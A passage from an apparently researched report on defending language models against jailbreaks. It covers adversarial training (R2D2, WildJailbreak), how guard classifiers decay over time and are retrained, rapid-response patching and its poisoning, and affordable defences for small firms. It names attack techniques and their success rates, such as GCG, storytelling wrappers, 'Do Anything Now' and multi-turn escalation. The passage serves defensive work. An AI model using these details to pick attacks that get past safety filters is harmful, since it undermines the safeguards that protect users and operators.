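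### R2D2, attacks that change during training

Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, together with HarmBench. It trains a model against GCG, the string-optimising attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. At about 20 minutes of GPU time per attack, GCG is too slow to run from scratch at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of unfinished attacks and improves them a little at a time:

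1. The developer creates a pool of 180 test cases. Each contains an attack prompt and the harmful reply that the attack tries to obtain.
2. At each training step, the software picks eight test cases at random and runs GCG on them for five rounds against the current version of the model.
3. It calculates how badly the model handles the eight updated attacks, and how well it handles ordinary conversations.
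4. It adjusts the model to improve on both.
5. Every 50 steps, it resets a random 20% of the pool, so that the attacks don't all become alike.

The adjustment in step 4 minimises the sum of three losses. Write $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives reply $t$ to prompt $x$. For test case $i$, with attack prompt $x_i$ and harmful reply $t_i$, the first two losses are

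$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i).$$

The away loss is large only when the attack works. If the model gives the harmful reply with probability 0.9, the loss is about 2.3, and at a probability of 0.01 it is about 0.01. This loss alone would train the model to avoid the harmful reply but not what to say instead, so the toward loss rewards a fixed refusal. The third loss is the usual fine-tuning loss on ordinary conversations, meant to preserve the model's abilities. Without it, a model could reach a low total loss by refusing everything.

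Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating eight new attacks from scratch at each step would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The Llama models differ from it in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of R2D2 training. Zephyr 7B is a fairer comparison because it was trained from the same Mistral base with similar code, but without the attacks. R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr against every attack in the test.

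The gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including two in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts. R2D2 was less robust than both Llama 2 models on average over a larger set of attacks, even though GCG succeeded more than five times as often against those two. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train against several different attacks.

The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, while Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues consider this consistent with preserving general performance. Losing half a point would be noticeable, but the two models also had different ordinary training data, which could explain some of the gap. In the WildJailbreak experiments, models that differed only in the amount of safety data scored between 5.86 and 6.29, with no clear trend. MT-Bench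 also isn't designed to detect over-refusal, because its questions don't resemble harmful ones.

### How far the training generalises

According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the premise of these defences is that training on varied attacks will generalise to unseen ones. Work from 2026 has tested this premise more directly than either of the 2024 projects did.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports an experiment with six families of published attack on a Mistral 7B model. The defence, a form of steering, corrects the model's internal activations as it runs instead of changing its weights. The researchers fitted it to one family, then to two, three and all six. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, which grades how much a response helps with the harmful request (lower is safer). The averages below are calculated from their scores.

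| Families used to fit the defence | Average score on those families | Average score on the three families added last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 29.6 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Fitting the defence to three attack families instead of one improved its score on the remaining families by only about 3 points, while fitting it directly to those remaining families improved the score by 22. So the defence worked on the attacks it was fitted to and not much else. Steering might generalise less well than training the weights, and the experiment used one small model, but R2D2's weaker results on attacks unlike GCG follow the same pattern.

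The experiment in *SoK* that fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench gives a more mixed picture. Most of the average gain carried over to new requests, but on HarmBench itself the effect varied widely by class of attack:

| Class of attack | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's output probabilities | 96% | 72% | 91% | 64% |
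| Conversation over several turns | 78.5% | 60% | 76% | 58% |
| Translation into other languages | 35% | 12% | 48% | 10% |
| Encoded text | 14% | 38% | 47% | 2% |

The strongest attacks still worked most of the time after training. Attacks using encoded text became more successful on one model and almost stopped working on the other. The scores after training are all even numbers, which would fit a test of 50 requests, so a difference of 10 points could be chance. The review gives two starting success rates for encoded text on Mistral (47% in this comparison and 68% in its main results). The large differences between classes are probably real, but the individual figures are rough.

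Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer an explanation. Adversarially trained models can refuse a complicated optimised attack and still answer when someone simply rewords or translates the request. Hu and colleagues trace this to the difference between two averages. Let $\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)$ be the model's loss on the worst variation of prompt $x$ within some limit, where $y$ is the reply. Training minimises the average over a fixed set of $n$ examples, but safety depends on the average over the whole distribution $q$ of what people might write:

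$$\mathcal{R}_{emp}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{rob}(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad \mathcal{R}_{pop}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

A stronger attack algorithm finds more effective variations of each example, but it doesn't add different kinds of examples. R2D2 searches intensively for variations of 180 test cases and leaves most of the language unexplored. WildJailbreak covers a much wider range of prompts but doesn't search for the most effective variation of each one.

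Hu and colleagues try to do both. For each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, they generate 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to a harmful answer and keep the 16 that work best against the model they are training. They generate the prompts with a diffusion language model, which can write a prompt to fit a given reply as well as a reply to fit a prompt. During training, they also perturb the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model being trained, which avoids GCG's slow search over text.

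The gap between the true average loss and the average loss used in training is provably at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generated prompts are from the ones people would really write. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly for natural language, so the bound gives a reason to expect a better generator to help, without guaranteeing anything about a particular model.

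Hu and colleagues report that their method makes models considerably more robust than earlier methods that train on static datasets. They tested it on JailbreakBench, which took some of its requests from HarmBench, so the training and test requests may overlap. They also found that the generated prompts transferred to other models much better than GCG's strings. Attacks that exploit something common to many models are more useful as shared training data than attacks fitted to one. A developer would still need some optimised strings, since SusFactor missed most of them when trained without them.

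An approach that needs fewer resources uses the model's own refusals. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a published jailbreak of the same request. The model already refuses the plain requests, and the training teaches it to respond to the jailbreaks in the same way. The test used 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format, so it can show that the training extends to new requests but not that it extends to new kinds of attack.

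### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how much commercial developers train on public jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety training data was closed for all frontier models, even those with open weights. *SoK* lists the alignment methods stated for ten models released between 2023 and 2025, with "not disclosed" for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3-235B. The entries for the other eight, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, data filtering or guardrails, don't mention published jailbreaks, though a list of methods might leave out such data even if the developer used it.

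The evidence that developers train their models on published attacks is indirect. Popular jailbreaks stop working on commercial models, but developers may be blocking them with filters. The Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench's data, though it may have done so only for testing.

This makes it harder for a smaller developer to choose an open-weight base model. A base model that refuses published attacks may be robust in general or may have been trained on those exact prompts, and the developer probably can't tell which from its documentation. The academic projects are much more open. The code for WildJailbreak, HarmBench and the diffusion method is public, as is WildJailbreak's data.

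### What a smaller developer can afford

Training with R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours, which would cost about $260 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. A developer would probably need several runs to find good settings, so a few thousand dollars is more realistic for a 7-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model would cost at least ten times as much.

The WildJailbreak team trained on 128 TPUs (Google's AI chips), but most of that work was ordinary instruction training on 300,000 general examples. The safety data can also be much smaller than the full set:

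| WildJailbreak examples added | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR, older jailbreaks | ASR, WildJailbreak's test attacks | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 6.9% | 22.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 200,000 | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

A tenth of the data brought most of the improvement. In a separate series of runs with 150,000 general examples, Jiang and colleagues found that even 2,000 safety examples helped significantly, but scoring above 95% on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal took up to 60,000. They built these models from a base with no safety training. A developer starting from a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests can gain less from this training and risks more, so they should test a small amount of data first.

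The compute may cost less than the staff time. *SoK* points out that this kind of defence doesn't carry over from one model to another, so a developer who switches to a new base model has to repeat the training and all the checks. Results on one model are also a poor guide to results on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases prompts and requires no training. It cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral 7B the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it. The Mistral figures are provisional because they come from a simple rule-based judge.

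**Data licences.** A company may be able to download a dataset without having the right to train a commercial product on it. WildJailbreak contains prompts written by GPT-4 and Mixtral, replies written by GPT-3.5, and tactics taken from real users' conversations. A company should check both the dataset's licence and the terms of the models that wrote the text. OpenAI's terms, for example, have restricted using its models' output to develop competing models.

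Consistency training avoids part of the problem, because the developer needs only the prompts and the model generates the refusals. A developer can likewise have its current model answer the harmless prompts, and in 2026 those answers would probably be better than GPT-3.5's.

**Checks for lost ability.** The developer should run the same tests on the model before and after training, but a small team's tests will usually detect only large losses. In the WildJailbreak experiments, every maths score was a multiple of 0.5%, which would fit a 200-question test. At that size, a score of 35% has a margin of error of more than 6 points either way. Reliably detecting a fall from 35% to 33% would take nearly 9,000 questions per model, or fewer if the developer looks only at the questions whose result changed.

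Over-refusal is easier to check because the failures can be so large. The jump from 0.8% to 54.4% in the harmful-only experiment would be obvious from 20 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The developer should write some of these for its own product. For example, after training on jailbreaks that hide homework questions in stories, the maths tutor should still help a pupil write a story about triangles.

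## Updating defences as attacks change

A defence that a developer trains once gets worse over time. It learned from the attacks that existed during training, but people drop attacks that stop working and share new ones. Harmless traffic also changes as users find new uses for the product.

Most of the evidence on updating defences concerns guard classifiers, because they take little compute to retrain. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a guard becomes less effective. They report that the safety training of a large deployed model is often months behind the newest jailbreaks.

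### A timeline of real jailbreaks

To measure decay, researchers need attacks with dates. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, using three sources:

- JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 distinct prompts and their vote counts from 188 archived snapshots. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring either the most popular ones (which a novice would find) or those gaining votes fastest (which an experienced user would try). This gave about 3,000 examples.
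- JailbreakHub is a dataset from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites. It supplied 2,674 supposed jailbreaks after the researchers removed duplicates, but they kept only about 900. Many of the others were stories written for a single purpose.
- WildChat contains real conversations with a public chatbot, and supplied the harmless prompts. The researchers read the 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer and found 54 more jailbreaks.

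Most of the jailbreaks were templates without a harmful request, so the researchers added a different request to each.

They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as a guard on the first month of data and ran it unchanged on the rest. At a strict threshold, where the guard flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 2.5% in the last month. Products that block automatically need strict thresholds because attacks are rare, so the decay affects them most.

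### What retraining recovered

Piet and colleagues then retrained the guard at regular intervals on all the data up to that point. Either people or the guard itself labelled the new prompts for the next round of training. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed when the guard flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | New human labels | Jailbreaks missed |
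|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | None | 2.0% |
| One month | Weekly, labels from people | Every prompt | 0.2% |
| One month | Weekly, guard's own labels | None | 0.2% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels, most uncertain half of the data | None | 2.2% |
| One week | None | None | 2.0% |
| One week | Weekly, labels from people | Every prompt | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly, guard's own labels | None | 2.5% |
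| One week | Every two months, guard's own labels | None | 3.7% |

When the guard was initially trained on a month of labelled data, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human ones. At the strict threshold, both cut the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%. With only a week of initial data, retraining the guard on its own labels was no better than not retraining it. If a guard labels a new attack as harmless, retraining on that label reinforces the mistake, and a guard with little initial training probably makes more such mistakes.

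Human labels made the update schedule much less important. Even with one week of initial data, a guard updated with human labels every two months missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks. The data averages about 540 prompts a week, which one person could label in about nine hours at a minute each. Labelling everything for a product with 1,000 requests a day would take about 117 hours a week, so its developer would have to label a sample.

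Smaller guards depended more on human labels. TinyLlama, about a third of the size of the main guard, missed 6.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 5.4% after retraining on its own labels and 0.3% after retraining on human labels. The researchers repeated only the main comparison with different random seeds, so the half-point differences in the table may be due to chance.

I am cautious about the success of self-labelling because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from the same 76 templates, so each week's attacks are mostly the previous week's with different harmful requests. The timeline also leaves out multi-turn conversations, and the researchers assume that attackers don't know about the guard or adapt to it.

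Self-labelling failed on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues generated prompts with two published automated methods that were absent from the timeline. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer, the retrained guard caught only 14% from one method and 10% from the other.

They also built a monitor that recognises jailbreaks by their effect. It looks only at prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer, separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request, and tests whether that part also unlocks ten other harmful requests. The monitor caught 79% and 51% of the same attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 1% on the main dataset. It needs the answer first, so it can't block an attack in time, but it can find examples for the next round of training.

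### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that no defence will stop every attack, and ask how quickly a developer can block a new one after seeing it. Their best method has five steps:

1. The developer notices a jailbreak that worked, for example because a slower check flagged the answer after the model had sent it.
2. A language model describes the technique and writes many variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The researchers asked for 1,000 per attack type.
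3. The developer adds an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer fine-tunes the input guard on both sets, in a single pass through the data.
5. The developer resets the threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless prompts as before.

The test used six types of attack, including encoded text, gradual escalation over several turns, and prompts that a second model rewrites until they work. The researchers used Llama Guard 2 to defend GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The harmful requests used in training didn't appear in the test.

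After the guard had seen one example of each type of attack, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on altered versions of them, which might use a different code or add a second trick. The second figure therefore shows how well the guard handles modified versions of known techniques, but it is weak evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with four cheaper defences. One used a language model to write text-matching rules, which also cut the attack success rate (ASR) more than fifteenfold on attacks like those already seen, but worked much less well on altered versions of them. The other three also reduced ASR, but by less than fine-tuning.

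Fine-tuning only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts in training and testing both came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the result look better than it is.

The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 12% when the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the single example to about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per type. The choice of generating model mattered less. Going from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered ASR by about 40%, and the steps in between didn't improve it consistently. A team with a limited budget should probably generate more variants before it pays for a larger generator.

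The generator has to apply the technique correctly, though. Peng and colleagues give examples of failed variants, including encoded prompts that decode to a harmless question. If such prompts are labelled harmful in the training data, the guard learns to flag anything encoded.

### What later versions found

The fullest evidence from a working product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this cycle that has updated the company's guard since April 2026. Staff first collect at least 30 examples of a new threat from customers, internal red-teaming, preprints and security forums. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the 1.7-billion-parameter guard.

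The update took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, meaning that the guard passed the company's tests. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the generating models were weak in that language, and staff took over. All these figures come from the vendor.

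The table shows the guard's F1 score out of 100 on three types of jailbreak after successive updates.

| Version of the guard | Rewriting in classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| After training on classical Chinese | 96.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| After three updates for new harmful topics | 95.2 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| After training on role-play | 96.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
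| After training on mathematical notation | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Each update gave lasting protection against the technique it targeted but did little against techniques the guard hadn't yet been updated for, so developers can't expect an update to cover new techniques. The gains carried over to test sets that the researchers built from published attacks of the same types, where the final scores were between 92 and 97.

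Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the detection of new attacks as well. Working with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot, they built a small guard that flags prompts unlike its training data and then trains on them. Llama Guard, an existing guard, caught 72% of 100 plain harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% after three kinds of rewriting. The new guard needed a median of two examples to reach its best detection rate on a new attack.

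However, the updates contained only attacks, and the scores suggest that this made the guard flag too many harmless prompts. When the researchers updated all of the guard's parameters, it caught every jailbreak but scored 0.800 to 0.801 on a set of 640 harmful and 314 harmless prompts, where a guard that flags everything would score 0.803. A lighter update that changed few parameters scored about 0.85, which is still not far above that. Anyone copying this method should add harmless prompts to every update, as Peng and colleagues and Sangfor do.

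The automatic trigger can also miss new kinds of harmful content that look like ordinary text. In Sangfor's comparison, AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two such kinds, so it never learned them. A developer can instead handle these by rewriting the description of what counts as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guards trained on data generated from written rules, so the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

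Developers can also generate attacks without waiting for examples. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard that trains continuously against an evolving attack generator, and reports that the guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine tests. That figure does not measure false alarms.

Rapid Response is vulnerable because attackers can supply its training examples. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting about 1% of the training data could make the updated guard block chosen kinds of harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks. They say that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards for its higher-risk models. A team that collects examples from open forums should read them before training and test the new guard on harmless prompts on many subjects.

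### What publication adds

Rapid Response needs only one example of an attack, but the developer has to obtain that example first. A large provider can find examples in its own traffic, while the developer of a small product may wait a long time to see one.

The WildChat data gives a rough idea of how long a product would take to collect examples of a new jailbreak technique from its own traffic. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or roughly one in 365. At that rate, a product with 1,000 requests a day would receive about three jailbreaks a day. If a new technique made up 5% of them, collecting the 30 examples that Sangfor uses would take about seven months. A product with 100,000 requests a day would collect them in a little over two days. The smaller product would also have to recognise the attacks, and some would succeed in the meantime. A toll-road assistant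 probably attracts fewer jailbreaks than a free chatbot, so it would take even longer.

A publication can supply the 30 examples on the first day. If it includes code, the team can generate as many examples as it needs, aimed at its own product. Even large companies use such material. Sangfor's staff, for example, get some of their evidence from preprints and forums.

Attackers can read a published jailbreak on the same day as developers, so the benefit of publication depends on how quickly developers update their defences. Peng and colleagues say that fast patching suits misuse where each failure does limited harm. If a single answer could cause a disaster, an update a day later doesn't help.

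### An update cycle for a small team

The times below are for a team that runs its own guard and has already automated most of the work. The first round will take longer. The measured times come from Ming and colleagues unless stated otherwise, and the estimates are mine.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for new attacks | 1–2 hours a week | Estimate |
| Reproduce the attack and collect examples | 2–8 hours | About 2 hours measured for confirming a threat and preparing the evidence; the rest is an estimate |
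| Generate variants and harmless examples | About 5 hours, mostly unattended | Measured, for about 4,000 examples |
| Check the examples | About 3 hours automated, plus 1–2 hours of reading | Automated part measured; reading estimated |
| Retrain the guard | About 6 hours | Measured, on eight H100 GPUs |
| Test for regressions | 2–4 hours | Estimate |
| Run the new guard without blocking | 1–3 days | Estimate |

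This adds up to 19 to 28 hours before the trial run, including about 5 to 14 hours of human work. A team could therefore finish within a week, and much faster if it skipped the trial run in an emergency. Renting the GPUs for one retraining would cost about $100 to $150 at an assumed $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. Yang and colleagues trained their much smaller guard from a general-purpose model in 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card.

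The team should follow several public sources, since any of them can disappear. JailbreakChat, which supplied most of the jailbreaks in the 2023 timeline, is no longer maintained. The team's own logs are useful mainly for finding prompts that the guard let through but that led to answers that a person or an output filter flagged.

Before reproducing an attack, the team should check that the model provider's terms allow such testing. It should then run the attack on a separate copy of the product with no customer data and with tools such as email or payments disconnected. The test requests can be harmless. For example, the maths tutor's developer can test whether a new technique gets the tutor to give homework answers.

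If a published attack fails at first, that doesn't show the product is safe, and it's worth trying several configurations before dropping the attack. Maple and colleagues ran each published attack repeatedly in a range of its documented configurations, and in some cases still couldn't reproduce the published attack success rate.

**Deciding whether to retrain.** A team can quickly test its current guard by running about 50 variants through it. If the guard catches them all, its true miss rate for that kind of variant is probably below about 7%, and the team can add the examples to its next scheduled update. If the guard misses several, the team should retrain now. Results from Piet and colleagues suggest that scheduled updates every month or two are enough if people check the labels.

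Training only on the examples the guard gets wrong could save money, but similar methods did badly in both studies that tried them. In the 2023 timeline, retraining on the most uncertain half of the data was no better than not retraining. At Sangfor, dropping all the examples that the old guard handled confidently lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points.

An update that improves a defence against one class of attack can weaken it against another. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the second version of Meta's Prompt Guard scored better than the first on standard benchmarks, but its average confidence on some kinds of disguised attack fell to between 0.02 and 0.23. An overall score would not have shown this drop, so developers should test each update on a fixed set of old attacks from each class, along with harmless prompts that resemble them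 and a sample of ordinary traffic.

Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The second rule compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an earlier threat could drop by up to 5 points in every round and the new version would still pass. Also comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this. A small test set can't measure a 5-point drop reliably, so someone should also read every prompt whose verdict changed between the two versions.

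Each round, Sangfor also retrains from the original base model on all the examples it has kept. If an update goes wrong, or someone later finds corrupted examples, the team can remove the bad examples and train again without carrying over the damage.

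## Protecting a product without an in-house red team

The update cycle in the last section assumes a team that runs its own guard classifier and can retrain it. An organisation without such a team can still benefit from a published attack, but usually only if someone else does part of the work. The model's provider can patch the model, or a cloud company can update a filter it hosts. The organisation can also install an open guard or train a defence on the published data.

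### What small firms do now

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to count how many small firms test or filter their AI products, so the evidence is indirect. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 2,112 businesses. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had practices for managing its cyber risks, or roughly 7% of all businesses. Many of the businesses using AI probably just have staff who use a chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to what firms that build AI applications do.

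Only 13% of them had run a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) in the past year, and 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. A firm that doesn't install a ready-made fix within two weeks is unlikely to retrain a classifier within a week. However, 64% of small businesses and 44% of micro businesses had an external security provider.

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), sponsored by Pacific AI, had 351 respondents. Among small firms (up to 500 employees), 36% had a plan for responding to AI incidents, compared with 62% of medium-sized firms and 51% of large ones. The survey gives two figures for the share of small firms that monitor their AI systems, 9% and 29%, so neither is usable.

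Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) covers 183 practitioners whom Lakera, a security vendor, recruited partly through its own network. Over 40% of those at mid-sized firms called their organisation underprepared. Many start-ups also felt underprepared, though a few rated themselves very highly. Most organisations that had adopted generative AI used a model hosted by its provider, and few hosted or fine-tuned their own. Most builders therefore depend mainly on the provider's patches.

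| Route | Cost to the builder | Delay | What it covers | What the builder still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider patches the model | Nothing extra on a hosted model | Up to the provider | Requests that the provider wants refused | Check the fix in the product; move to the patched version |
| Cloud company updates its filter | Free, or a fee that grows with traffic | Up to the vendor | General kinds of harm and known attack styles | Switch it on, choose the settings, measure false alarms |
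| Builder installs an open guard | Free download; about $1,500 a month for an always-on GPU at $2 an hour, or almost nothing for a very small guard | Until the next release, if there is one | Attacks similar to the guard's training data | Host it, set the threshold, watch for new versions |
| Builder trains on the data | Roughly $100–150 of GPU time and 5–14 hours of work per update for a mid-sized guard, more the first time | About a week | Any attack with enough examples, including attacks on the product's own rules | Everything |

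The first two delays are hard to look up, but a builder can measure them by rerunning a published attack every day and noting when it stops working.

### Waiting for the model's provider

When a provider patches a hosted model, every product built on it gets the fix without any work by the builders. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* gives an idea of how well this protected products in practice. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including some that protect against jailbreaks.

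The testers chose 17 chatbots and writing tools from a list of the most popular AI web products. They entered prompts on each product's ordinary web page, used its default model and judged the answers by hand. Five of their eight goals were to elicit harmful content, such as malware or hate speech, and three were to extract the system prompt, training data and personal data. For each goal they tried eight well-known strategies, six that used a single message and two that used several turns. They wrote five prompts per strategy and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 3,400 attempts per goal across the 17 products.

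Every product was vulnerable to at least one jailbreak. Attacks seeking harmful content succeeded 20.7% to 28.3% of the time with a single message, depending on the goal, and 39.5% to 54.6% of the time over several turns. Attempts to extract training data or personal data almost always failed.

"Do Anything Now", a famous prompt that gives the model an unrestricted persona, succeeded only 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, while wrapping the request in a story, also a well-known technique, succeeded 52.1% to 73.9% of the time. Unit 42 thinks developers had trained their models against the famous prompt. Storytelling is much harder to patch because people have many legitimate reasons to ask for stories.

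The data are from November 2024, and Unit 42 withholds the products' names. It didn't test the underlying models by themselves, so it's unclear from the results whether the products added any protection. Unit 42 acknowledges that its comparison of single-message and multi-turn attacks is unfair, because it picked the two multi-turn strategies it had found most effective. Judging by Cisco's 2026 test, the best models have improved since then, so a builder's choice of provider now matters a great deal.

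Builders often can't do much about a flaw that a model's provider hasn't fixed. Security Magazine reports that organisations fix 69% of all serious flaws found by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, but only 21% of the high-severity flaws it finds in products built on language models. Cobalt's chief technology officer, quoted by TechIntelPro, attributes the lower rate largely to flaws inside the models, which security staff often can't fix directly.

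This route does not work for a frozen model. If a builder downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, nobody outside the company can patch that copy. The original developer may release a better version, but the builder then has to switch, repeat any fine-tuning and test the product again. Some builders will put this off, judging by how they treat ordinary software. Tyler Woo of the security vendor Orca reports that 81% of organisations that deploy AI software packages have at least one known vulnerability. Those are flaws in code, and a fix often already exists.

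### Attacks that carry over from the base model

A downloaded model can keep its weaknesses after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues tested this with eight public chat models of around 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one separately on five ordinary datasets, such as maths problems and coding exercises, to make 40 private models. They then developed attacks using the public model and other models fine-tuned from it, without querying the private model they were targeting.

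On average, the attacks worked on 62.6% to 89.0% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the base model. Compressing the private model to save memory made little difference, and further safety training reduced the rate only moderately. Six existing defences, tested on four of the base models, never brought the average below 47%. Inherited weaknesses don't explain all of this, because attacks developed on a base model other than the private model's own also often worked more than 60% of the time, though attacks developed on the right one usually did better.

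Tan and colleagues propose a defence for organisations that fine-tune a base model. Before fine-tuning, the organisation secretly reorders and rescales the model's internal parameters in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. This reduced the attacks' success rates from 67–89% to 18–31%, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks.

The protection lasts only while the exact rearrangement (the "key") stays secret. Random guessing didn't help the attacker much. The best of ten guesses reached about 30% on average, and each guess took roughly 12 GPU-hours. An attacker who had the private weights could probably reconstruct an approximate key, so the defence doesn't help a developer that publishes its model.

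It isn't obvious why the defence works. The disguised copy gives the same answers as the public model, so before fine-tuning, any prompt that jailbreaks one jailbreaks the other. Any protection must come from fine-tuning, which presumably changes the two models differently. The main test used only one kind of attack. Many published jailbreaks are handwritten and don't rely on the base model's internals, so a builder shouldn't expect this defence to replace a filter.

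### Switching on a hosted filter

A hosted filter can protect a frozen model because the vendor updates the filter separately. Unit 42 recommends filtering both prompts and responses, combining several types of filter and using the strongest settings. In its earlier research on one multi-turn attack, strong filtering cut the attack success rate by 89.2 percentage points on average. That result covers only one attack technique, and the strongest settings usually block more harmless messages too.

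A filter also can't fully make up for a weak model. In a separate study of guardrails, Unit 42 found that output filters rarely raised false alarms, mostly because the models had already refused or avoided writing anything harmful. When a model did write something harmful, the filters didn't reliably catch it.

If thousands of products use the same filter, an attack that gets past it can reach all of them. Suppose 20 products each have a different filter that misses 5% of attacks, and the misses are independent. A random attack gets into one product on average. If all 20 share one such filter, the average is still one, but each attack gets into either all of the products or none.

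However, attackers don't pick at random. Someone who tries 20 different attacks on the shared filter has about a 64% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on all 20 products. With separate filters, each attack would usually work on only a few products.

With a shared filter, the vendor can fix a weakness for all its customers at once. It also sees attacks on all of them, so it might collect enough examples of a new technique in hours, while a small product would need months. Whether a shared filter is better overall depends on how fast the vendor responds. A builder can hedge by adding a second filter from another supplier, but filters are often trained on overlapping public data and so may miss the same attacks.

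The other weakness is that a general filter doesn't check the product's own rules. It blocks hateful or dangerous text, so it will let the maths tutor give away the answer to question 7 or an airline's assistant offer a customer a free upgrade. The builder has to enforce such rules, preferably in ordinary code. For example, if the booking system requires a voucher number to issue an upgrade, it will still require one after a customer jailbreaks the assistant.

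### Installing an open guard or training one

An open guard gives the builder more control than a hosted filter. Customers' messages don't have to leave the company's servers, and the builder decides when to change versions. But the guard stays as it was on the day of download, so it goes out of date. Attackers can also download it and try thousands of prompts against it without leaving any trace in the builder's logs.

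Of the four routes, only training on published data can teach a defence the product's own rules. The tutor's developer could insert 20 homework questions into each of 50 published jailbreak templates to make 1,000 training examples, then add 1,000 harmless messages.

This route fails if nobody has time for it. In Gradient Flow's survey, 54% of small firms said that prioritizing speed to market held back their AI governance, and 40% cited a lack of budget. It also fails if the published data contain mistakes or planted examples that the team doesn't notice.

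### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

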